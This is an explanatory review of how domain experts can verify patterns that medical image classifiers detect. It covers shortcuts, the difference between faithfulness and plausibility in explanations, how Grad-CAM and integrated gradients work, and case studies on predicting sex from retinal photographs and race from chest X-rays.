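# Can domain experts verify the patterns that image classifiers find? What interpretability methods contribute

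## What an expert has to check when a classifier finds a pattern

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each of several categories or outcomes, such as "fracture" and "no fracture". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which turn pixels into scores through many layers of simple arithmetic. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) explains that these networks learn which features to extract from images without anyone specifying them. A network can therefore use a pattern that specialists have never described, as when a classifier predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

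A pattern is any property of images that is statistically related to a label and that a classifier can exploit, whether or not anyone has named it. Some patterns are facts about the body, cell or animal in the picture, while others are artefacts of how people made or selected the pictures. Verification means working out which kind a pattern is, and much of it falls to domain experts, who know the subject but usually did not build the classifier. Interpretability methods, which partly show how a network reaches its output, could help them. Salahuddin and colleagues list the discovery of new imaging biomarkers (measurable signs of a condition) among the possible uses of these methods.

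### How a classifier learns, and what a good score proves

Training starts from images with known labels. The classifier in *Multispectral Infrared Colony Phenotyping for High‐Throughput Microbiological Control of Waters* is typical. For each infrared image of a microbial colony, it returns 11 probabilities, one per class. A formula called the loss measures how far these are from the right answer. Here the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the true class, so a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The training program adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, in small steps that lower the loss. Nothing in this procedure refers to biology, so the classifier can learn to use any property of the pixels that lowers the loss.

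A large network can also memorise its training images, so developers test it on images held out of training. *Deep Learning–Guided Retinal Vascular Morphometric Quantification* describes classifiers that distinguish mutant from normal mice using images of the retina. The developers held out 15% of the mice and kept all images of each mouse on the same side of the split, since a classifier might otherwise score well by recognising individual animals. They also replaced two corners of every image with random noise to reduce the influence of overlays from the imaging equipment.

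The usual measure of a classifier is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. If the images held no information about the label, scores for positive and negative held-out cases would follow the same distribution, and the AUC would be near 0.5. An AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that some pattern exists.

High accuracy on held-out images does not show which pattern a classifier uses. Held-out images often come from the same clinics and machines as the training images and share their peculiarities. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. Scanner type is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but comes from how people made or selected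 the images. A classifier that uses a shortcut can score as well on a test set from the same hospitals as one that uses real signs of fracture.

A classifier network represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer computes the scores from that list. The numbers come without descriptions of what they represent, so looking inside the network does not directly show an expert which pattern it found.

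Developers have responded to this opacity in two ways. Some build a model whose reasoning a person can follow, such as one that scores named clinical concepts and then computes a diagnosis from those scores. Others train an unrestricted network and produce a "post-hoc" explanation afterwards. A heat map, which marks the image regions credited with a decision, is a post-hoc explanation. A counterfactual image, which is a version of the picture altered so that the classifier's decision changes, usually is too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and that developers should build interpretable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. But building the explanation into the model does not remove every doubt. Salahuddin and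 colleagues report findings that a model's "concepts" can carry information beyond what their names suggest.

### Detection, recognition and endorsement

Discussions of AI discovery tend to conflate three achievements. Detection is the classifier's success on new images. Recognition is an expert's ability to pick out the pattern in new images without the classifier. Endorsement is an expert's judgement that the pattern is genuine and belongs in the field's knowledge or practice. Medicine has examples of each without the other two.

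In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and obtained AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for Black patients in three large datasets. Clinical experts cannot do this from the same images, and the paper does not propose a new radiological sign. The researchers define race as a social, political and legal construct, and they warn that a medical classifier could use race without any radiologist noticing.

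Experts can sometimes recognize a pattern without a classifier. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 specialist breast readers 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate each one from 0 to 100. Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer but showed no visible sign of it at the time. The median reader separated these from 40 normal mammograms with an AUC of about 0.555, and 20 of the 23 scored above 0.5. The effect is small, and Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), who replicated it in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, also called the signal weak. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* mentions changes in breast texture, but what the readers respond to is still a hypothesis.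 Radiologists do not yet have a defined sign to write in a report, and Brennan and colleagues suggested only that the impression might one day help to tailor screening.

Pathologists generally treat ballooned liver cells, which are swollen, as essential to diagnosing a serious form of fatty liver disease (NASH, since renamed MASH), and researchers running drug trials must show that these cells are gone before claiming that the disease has resolved. Yet when Brunt, Clouston and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of ballooned hepatocyte feature recognition*, asked nine internationally known liver pathologists to mark every ballooned cell in ten biopsy images, the pathologists often disagreed on whether an image contained any. Their kappa was only 0.197, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the image with the most ballooning, individual counts ran from 43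 to 221. The pathologists agreed better on which images had more ballooning and which had less, and Brunt and colleagues concluded that ballooning is a spectrum on which experts draw the line in different places. Onoiu, Parada Domínguez and Joven (2025), in *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies*, still found no explicit definition of ballooning in a leading scoring system.

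The three can also occur together, as they largely did for a colon cancer feature that *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023) describes. A classifier led researchers to the feature, and pathologists then learned to score it.

### Four questions that detection leaves open

Even when a classifier has a high AUC, an expert still has to check which feature of the image predicts the label, whether the classifier uses that feature, whether a person can see it, and whether the pattern holds in other models and datasets.

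An expert has to check what carries the signal, and researchers can help by testing rival explanations. Banerjee and colleagues tried to predict race from body mass index alone and got AUCs of 0.55 and 0.52. The distribution of diseases gave 0.61 and 0.57 in two datasets. When they removed bone-density information from the X-rays, the classifiers still predicted race with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These experiments make several simple explanations unlikely, but they did not identify the right one, because performance persisted across all parts of the image and all levels of detail. More recent systems look inside the network for features that people can name. *Glyph* (2026), which extracts such features from clinical data, found that radiology reports were enough to interpret 52.5% of one set of image features, with 75% accuracy on a discrimination test as the threshold. Radiologists who looked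 at the images themselves could identify a meaning for many of the remaining features, so a missing description may reflect what the reports leave out.

An expert has to check whether the classifier uses the pattern, because a network can hold information that plays no part in its decision. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its embeddings, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. The embeddings therefore contained information about race, but the disease predictions need not have depended on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a layer trained this way can extract information even from a network with random weights, and recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison.

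To show that a classifier uses a suspected feature, an expert has to change that feature and see whether the output changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies this idea to heat maps from medical models that process images and text together. It tests whether a map overlaps the right region better than control boxes do, whether it matches radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output. Every image-and-text model tested failed at least one check, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

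An expert has to check whether a person can see the pattern. A fair test uses new images, gives the viewer no assistance and compares the results with chance. Pointing to the pattern in an image the classifier has already marked is not enough. The test should also rule out easier cues. Brennan and colleagues, for example, checked that breast density did not differ significantly between the groups of mammograms, and that the effect remained after they removed the two highest-rated cases. Viewers' consistency should be checked separately. Brunt and colleagues showed their pathologists the same slides again three months later, some of them rotated or mirrored, without telling them.

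An expert has to check whether the pattern holds on data from other institutions. The chest X-ray classifiers of Banerjee and colleagues kept AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on such data, while the AUC of their chest CT classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.87 on one outside dataset and 0.90 on another. Good performance elsewhere is evidence that the pattern is not a quirk of one hospital or one network. It cannot rule out a shortcut common to all the hospitals, such as imaging sicker patients with the same type of portable machine.

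### When an expert's acceptance is evidence

An expert's endorsement of a pattern counts as verification only if experts are more likely to endorse genuine patterns than artefacts. Likewise, an explanation from an interpretability method helps verification only if it makes experts more likely to accept genuine patterns than artefacts.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Write G for "the pattern is genuine" and A for "experts accept it":

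P(G | A) = P(A | G) P(G) / [P(A | G) P(G) + P(A | not G) P(not G)]

In a hypothetical example, experts review 200 patterns, half of them genuine and half artefacts, and accept 90% of the genuine ones. If they also accept 60% of the artefacts, they accept 90 genuine patterns and 60 artefacts, so an accepted pattern has a 60% chance of being genuine, barely better than the 50% chance before review. If they accept only 10% of the artefacts, they accept 90 genuine patterns and 10 artefacts, and the chance is 90%. The experts accept the same share of genuine patterns in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they accept artefacts.

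When an expert accepts a pattern, the odds that it is genuine are multiplied by the acceptance rate for genuine patterns divided by the rate for artefacts. This ratio is 1.5 in the weaker case and 9 in the stronger. An explanation that raises both rates in the same proportion does not change the ratio, even if experts like it. The result also depends on how common genuine patterns are. If only one in five is genuine, an accepted pattern has a 27% chance of being genuine in the weaker case and a 69% chance in the stronger. A study that shows experts only genuine patterns cannot measure the ratio, because it does not test how often they accept artefacts.

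Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design in 2022. They trained some models to rely on a planted artefact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background), confirmed that others ignored it, and compared the explanations produced for each kind. Heat-map methods could pick out a visible artefact that the researchers already knew about, but they sometimes also highlighted it when the model did not use it. In a separate test, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and no explanation method was effective for those who had not been warned about the artefact. The participants were not specialists judging images from their own field, so the result may not hold for radiologists or pathologists. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured the difference between the two kinds of model in another way and reached a less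 negative conclusion, that some explanations may reveal an unknown artefact. However, an expert might not notice a difference between explanations even when it can be measured.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An expert can find an explanation convincing even when it misrepresents what the classifier does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive the user.

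*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows, using breast MRI, that heat maps can look plausible to an expert and still differ in how faithfully they reflect what the classifier used. The test removes image patches in the order in which a heat map ranks them and tracks the classifier's confidence. A faster fall in confidence indicates a more faithful map. Most of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis marked the lesion in malignant cases, so a radiologist might have found them similarly convincing. But their scores, averaged over all classes, ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, where lower is better and a random ordering of patches scored 0.512. The scores also depend on how patches are removed. When the researchers painted patches black instead of removing them from the network's computation, most methods scored about the same as the random ordering. The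 study covers a single task and a classifier with only 57% accuracy.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters is open to dispute, but an expert judging a new pattern needs to know what the classifier responded to before anyone can check whether the pattern is real. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to people who make decisions with AI advice, and that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person check the answer, as a highlighted path lets anyone confirm that a maze has a way out. The paper limits this argument to individual decisions and sets aside auditing and the discovery of knowledge. An explanation of a new pattern gives the expert no comparable way to check the answer. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, a faithful heat map that highlights the tag looks absurd to a radiologist but is very useful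 because it exposes the shortcut. An unfaithful map that highlights a lesion instead hides the shortcut and makes the artefact easier to accept. Plausibility also depends on what the expert already knows, so an expert may reject a real discovery because a faithful map of an unfamiliar pattern looks wrong.

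## Why classifiers detect what experts do not see

Experts can miss a pattern for at least four reasons. It may be real anatomy that is too faint, or too thinly spread across the image, for the eye to pick up. It may be a real, visible sign that nobody had reason to look for. It may be a shortcut that comes from the equipment, the hospital or the way patients were selected. Or it may lie in pixel statistics that people do not perceive. These causes can act together, and probably do in the two best-known cases, the detection of sex from retinal photographs and of race from chest X-rays.

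### Anatomy too faint or spread out for the eye

A classifier can add up many small differences, each of them useless to a person. Suppose that men and women differ in some retinal measurement by 0.2 standard deviations. The two groups overlap almost completely, and the measurement alone separates them with an AUC of about 0.56. If there are n independent measurements like this one, each following a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, the best combined score has

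AUC = Φ(0.2 √n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 42 measurements the AUC is about 0.82, and with 180 it is about 0.97. Real measurements overlap in the information they carry, so a classifier would need more of them. But an ophthalmologist could study any single one for years without noticing a difference between the sexes.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from photographs of the retina. They trained their models on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The models also predicted age to within 3.26 years, systolic blood pressure to within 11.23 mmHg and smoking status with an AUC of 0.71. Ophthalmologists already knew that cardiovascular disease can narrow the small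 arteries of the retina, so they had some idea of where a blood-pressure signal might come from, but they had no idea where a signal for sex might come from.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the sex result with a classifier that clinicians built without writing code, using a commercial service that designs the network automatically. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. These counts come from the paper's tables; the abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs. On 1,287 later photographs from 728 other participants, the classifier had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. A second training run gave the same AUC. For one test photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the classifier predicted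 the genetic sex. One photograph is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if the classifier responds to the body.

On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. These patients were older, averaging 64.0 years against 55.7, and the hospital used a different camera model. Many of them also had disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues therefore divided the photographs by whether any lesion reached the area around the fovea. The classifier was right for 85.4% of the 144 eyes without such a lesion and 69.4% of the 108 eyes with one. After adjustment for age, the odds of a correct answer for eyes with a foveal lesion were 0.36 times the odds for eyes without one (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.70).

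Among eyes with a healthy fovea, accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than in UK Biobank, so the new hospital and camera by themselves seem to have made little difference. This is evidence against the classifier relying on a quirk of the UK Biobank equipment, although both cameras came from the same manufacturer and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some patients were in both datasets. The comparison between eyes with and without foveal disease suggests, but does not prove, that the fovea or the tissue near it carries part of the signal. Eyes with foveal disease may also differ from healthy eyes in other parts of the retina, and a lesion could disturb the classifier's score even if the fovea normally contributes nothing.

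Heat maps from the two groups' models highlighted different regions. Ophthalmologists who looked at the maps from Poplin and colleagues repeatedly noted that the macula, the central region that contains the fovea, was highlighted when the model predicted sex. The maps from Korot and colleagues highlighted the optic nerve and the large curved blood vessels above and below the macula.

The classifier still predicted sex with 77.0% accuracy on 714 UK Biobank test photographs that two retina specialists had set aside as too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. A simpler explanation is that it uses coarse features that may remain visible in poor photographs. The specialists required a clear view of the macula, the optic nerve and the main vessels, and enough sharpness to rule out lesions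 the size of a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel). A photograph can fail that standard and still show the overall colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve enters the eye) and the course of the large vessels, all of which differ between the sexes.

### Real signs that nobody had reason to look for

Ophthalmologists do not need to work out a patient's sex from the retina, a task that Korot and colleagues say has no clinical use in itself. Specialists also get no feedback on it during training or practice, so their failure to see a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is not visible.

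The most direct evidence comes from conventional measurements of the retina. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 1,653 healthy right eyes from people aged 40 or older on the Japanese island of Kumejima. A person marked the fovea, the edge of the optic disc and the points where the main vessels cross a circle around the disc. Software then computed 42 measurements: the angles of the vessels, the position of the fovea relative to the disc, the ratio of the disc's shortest to its longest diameter, and the colour of nine small areas.

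To combine the measurements, Yamashita and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that discourages large weights. It chooses the list of weights β that maximises

Σᵢ [yᵢ xᵢβ − log(1 + exp(xᵢβ))] − λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where xᵢ holds the measurements of eye i and yᵢ its sex, coded as 0 or 1. The first sum rewards weights that make the recorded sexes probable. The second penalises large weights, which would let the formula fit accidents of the sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested the method on each eye in turn after fitting the weights to the other 1,652. It was right for 80.4% of them.

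Unlike a neural network, this model uses named features as inputs. Women's optic discs were more oval, their retinal vessels lay closer to the fovea, and the retina around the disc was greener. A person could check each of these with a ruler and a colour chart. On the combined score, which runs from 0 for the most masculine to 1 for the most feminine, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, so many men still score higher than many women. Both causes described so far therefore seem to apply to the retinal case, since the differences are small and nobody had been looking for them.

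Results in children are a further reason to think that the differences are anatomical. In an earlier study that followed children, the same approach was right in 56.3% of cases at age eight and a half and 73.1% at eleven and a half. An artefact of the camera seems unlikely to become stronger as children grow up. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that sex hormones may be responsible, since puberty begins at around ten, but they have not tested this directly.

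None of this shows that the neural networks use the same features. Yamashita and colleagues think their measurements miss part of the difference, because they compare their 80.4% with an accuracy of 97% for the networks. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 97% comes from Poplin and colleagues, who reported an AUC of 0.97, not an accuracy. The classifier of Korot and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 but was right only 86.5% of the time. The populations also differ. Some gap probably remains, and no one has yet identified what accounts for it.

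In other fields, experts could have seen the signs all along. Pathologists learned to score the colon cancer feature that Wulczyn and Liu describe after a classifier had led researchers to it, so faintness cannot have been the main reason they had missed it. Researchers have since tried to train ophthalmologists in a similar way to tell a patient's sex from the retina.

### Shortcuts from equipment, site and patient selection

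Experts can overlook a shortcut that is in plain view. Radiologists ignore the letter that marks the left or right side of a chest X-ray because it has nothing to do with disease. A classifier may still use it to predict disease if hospitals with more sick patients use different markers from other hospitals.

Classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a clear example. Developers needed X-rays of infected patients quickly, and many took them from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Every difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained classifiers on such data and found that they were highly accurate on held-out images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Heat maps and artificially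 altered images indicated that the classifiers relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts still worked at other hospitals, so testing the classifier there did not always expose them. A radiologist would have found these shortcuts especially hard to recognize, because COVID-19 visibly changes the lungs. Someone who knew that the classifier was highly accurate could easily assume it had detected those changes, or subtler versions of them.

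The evidence is more complicated for self-reported race in X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues (published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author) made an unusually thorough attempt to find out what their classifiers were using. Body mass index, disease labels, bone density and other simple explanations did not account for the result. On mammograms, breast density predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, and density and age together gave 0.61. The image classifier did far better than both, with an AUC that the paper gives as 0.84 in one table and 0.91 in another. On chest X-rays without any disease finding, the AUC for Black patients was 0.94, almost the same as for all X-rays. Performance also varied little with patients' age or sex. The researchers reasoned that if the classifiers had been picking up the accumulated effects of worse health, race should have been easier to predict in older patients.

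They then tried to find where in the image the signal was. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained new classifiers with one square blacked out. Whichever square they removed, the AUC for separating white patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. When they trained on a single square instead, each of the top three squares gave 0.87 or 0.88 and each of the middle three gave 0.81 or 0.82. Only the bottom centre square, at 0.60, held little information. Covering the regions marked by a heat map left the AUC above 0.86. Classifiers did best on the whole image, less well on the area outside the lungs, and worst on the lungs alone. In chest CT scans, slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest were about equally informative.

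Removing any corner changed almost nothing in these experiments, which is evidence that the classifier does not rely on a single marker in a corner. The experiments are much weaker evidence against shortcuts in general, because the settings of the X-ray machine, or the software that processes the image afterwards, can change contrast across the whole image. Such a change would remain after any square was removed and would be present in most squares, as would a difference in anatomy that extends across the chest.

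Banerjee and colleagues judged that such technical factors were not enough to explain how their classifiers recognised race. The classifiers kept working at other institutions, and in two of the datasets, they argued, all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, whatever their race. Lotter (2024) tested this more directly on two large public collections of chest X-rays in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*. He found that technical parameters, including how the image's range of brightness is set and how much of the body it shows, influenced the predictions of classifiers trained to recognise race. The effect partly reflected differences already present in the clinical data. Correcting for these parameters, without using patients' race, also reduced the known tendency of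 disease classifiers to miss illness more often in underserved groups.

Lotter expects image acquisition to be only one of many factors that contribute to the signal. His result does mean that two groups of images from the same hospital can differ technically, because patients may be imaged on different machines, standing or lying down, and with different framing. Race prediction probably relies on a mixture of anatomy and acquisition, in proportions that are not yet known.

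### Pixel statistics that people do not perceive

A classifier can also use regularities in an image that a person would not see even when looking at the right place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. In their account a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

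E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a change too small for a person to notice can make it predict the wrong label.

To show that such features help classifiers, the researchers trained one on altered photographs. They started with a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a category at random, used an already trained network to alter the pixels very slightly until that network assigned the photograph to the chosen category, and relabelled the photograph to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog with the label "cat". A new classifier trained only on these photographs correctly classified about 63% of normal,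 unaltered test photographs, where guessing would give 10%. It could not have learned this from the visible content of the training photographs, because the labels were random with respect to that content. It must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also applied to normal photographs.

The experiment used everyday photographs, and the definition concerns sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as invisibility. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can be accurate on new images by using patterns that mean nothing to a human observer, even without cues such as a hospital marker or an unusual camera.

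Medical images seem to contain information of this sort. Banerjee and colleagues filtered chest X-rays before training models to predict race, keeping only coarse structure in one case and only fine detail in the other. Predictions from coarse structure remained accurate until the images were obviously blurred. When only fine detail was left, they remained accurate long after the images had stopped showing any recognisable anatomy and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Prediction even stayed above chance when the researchers shrank each X-ray to four pixels by four. An image that small can hold little more than the broad distribution of light and dark, which depends on the patient's build but also on exposure and framing. The information is therefore present in forms that no radiologist uses, and it may still come from either the body or the machine.

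In a recent materials science study, two networks reached similar accuracy in different ways. Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published it in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, and Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* summarises the findings. The networks used X-ray diffraction data to estimate how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystal forms, the alpha and beta phases. When X-rays pass through a crystal, its regular layers of atoms scatter them in particular directions. The resulting peaks of intensity, called Bragg reflections, reveal the crystal's structure.

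Both networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and one was then also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Finally, the researchers trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, a kind of heat map, indicated that the network not trained on simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

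The inputs were almost certainly images, because networks first trained on photographs take images as input and "pixel noise" would otherwise make no sense. *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Yue, Mehdi and colleagues from the same university, also used two-dimensional patterns from this alloy and simulated data. Strictly speaking, the networks were not classifiers, because they estimated proportions instead of choosing between categories, but the problem is the same.

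It is less clear why noise should predict an alloy's composition. With only 250 patterns, the background could easily vary between samples or measuring sessions, and the network might have learned those differences. It would then be using a shortcut made of pixel statistics. A pattern can be both imperceptible and a shortcut, because the first term describes whether people can see it and the second describes where it comes from. An imperceptible texture might equally come from the tissue itself, and it would then be a real discovery even though no one could see it.

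### What an expert can conclude from accuracy and invisibility

An expert cannot tell from high accuracy alone which of the four causes is at work, because any of them can make a classifier accurate in a way the expert cannot see. For example, the classifiers for sex in retinal images and for COVID-19 in chest X-rays both did very well on held-out images, but the first probably relied largely on anatomy, while the second relied heavily on shortcuts.

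A pattern that specialists have never seen is not necessarily a subtle biological truth, but it may still be real. Optic discs differed in shape between men and women before anyone had a reason to compare them.

The materials scientists had an advantage that ophthalmologists and radiologists lack. They knew from physics that the answer should come from the Bragg reflections, so they could immediately suspect a network that relied on anything else. Nobody knows beforehand where in the retina a person's sex should appear. The expert has to find the pattern and judge it at the same time, and the right next step depends on why the classifier detects something the expert does not, which is still unknown. Measurement can reveal faint anatomy, and training may be enough for experts to recognize a sign they have overlooked. If they suspect a shortcut, researchers need images collected so that the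 equipment and the selection of patients are no longer tied to the label. If the pattern lies in pixel statistics that people cannot perceive, the evidence has to come from something other than sight.

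## What heat maps tell an expert

An expert who wants to know what a classifier responds to will usually see a heat map first, often one made with a method called Grad-CAM. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies that use retinal images to predict disease in organs other than the eye. It describes Grad-CAM maps as highlighting the regions that drive a prediction. An expert can judge how far to rely on that description by looking at how Grad-CAM calculates the maps.

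### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Filters in early layers tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and filters in later layers to more complex features such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its features are the most complex that still have a position in the image.

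The calculation starts from y, the classifier's score for one class before its conversion into a probability. A program computes the gradient of y with respect to every number in every feature map. The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in row i and column j of feature map k increased slightly. The program then averages the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight:

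αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose a toy network has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for the second are −0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.3, so its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
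|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The heat map is strongest at the top left, where the first filter responds most. It is blank at the bottom right because the second filter's strong response there counts against the class.

The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the feature maps. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network, has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth blobs in published figures appear when software stretches this grid to the size of the image. In a typical retinal photograph, the optic disc would be about two cells wide, and even a main blood vessel would be much narrower than one cell. Each number in a late layer also depends on an area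 of the image much larger than its cell, so the evidence may lie partly outside the highlighted square.

Averaging the gradients loses information too. If a filter's response raises the score in the upper half of the image and lowers it by the same amount in the lower half, the average gradient is zero. The classifier depends on the filter, but the filter's feature map adds nothing to the heat map. A classifier that checks whether a vessel runs high or low could work this way.

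To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces the score back to individual pixels while discarding negative signals. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also works at the level of pixels. It compares the image x with a baseline x̄, often a completely black image, and follows the score S as the baseline gradually turns into the image. The credit for pixel j is

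(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. This solves a problem with simple gradients. Suppose that a score rises with the brightness of a pixel until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays level. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, as if the pixel did not matter, but integrated gradients gives it a credit of 1, which is how much it raised the score. The credits for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. They depend on the choice of baseline, however. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the classifier relies on its being black.

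### A location without a property

An expert who wants to recognise a pattern needs to know which property of a region matters, such as its colour, its texture, the width of a vessel or the sharpness of an edge. Grad-CAM discards this information when it adds the feature maps together. In the toy example, the top left cell has a value of 2.0 because the first filter responds there. If that filter responds to redness, the expert should look at colour. A different network with a filter for sharp edges could produce the same heat map, and the expert should then look at edges. Integrated gradients gives a more precise location but does not show which property matters either. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed how input features interact or what logic the network uses. Salahuddin and colleagues likewise list as a limitation that medical heat maps in general do not explain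 how the marked regions contribute to a prediction.

Diabetic retinopathy is the damage that diabetes does to the retina. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell men from women in photographs of affected eyes. They selected 2,967 photographs in which the two sexes were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. One classifier started from a network trained on everyday photographs and reached an AUC of 0.72 on 448 test images. The other started from a network that had already learned to predict sex from healthy retinas and reached 0.75.

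Guided Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified test images marked the macula in women, and the optic disc and the large vessels that curve around the macula in men. The group's earlier maps of healthy eyes had marked similar regions in both sexes, so Delavari and colleagues proposed that the disease itself may differ between women and men. Women might be at higher risk of macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, and men at higher risk of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced stage in which abnormal new vessels grow. They presented this as a hypothesis and warned that the maps do not show which lesions or other features the classifier uses.

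Many other explanations fit the same maps. At the macula, the classifier could be responding to swelling, fatty deposits, small haemorrhages, pigment or the way light reflects from the centre. It could also be responding to ordinary anatomy, since Yamashita and colleagues found that women's retinal vessels lie closer to the fovea than men's. Around the optic disc, it could be responding to new vessels, but also to the shape of the disc, the course of normal vessels or the colour of the surrounding retina. Several of these features differ between the sexes in healthy eyes.

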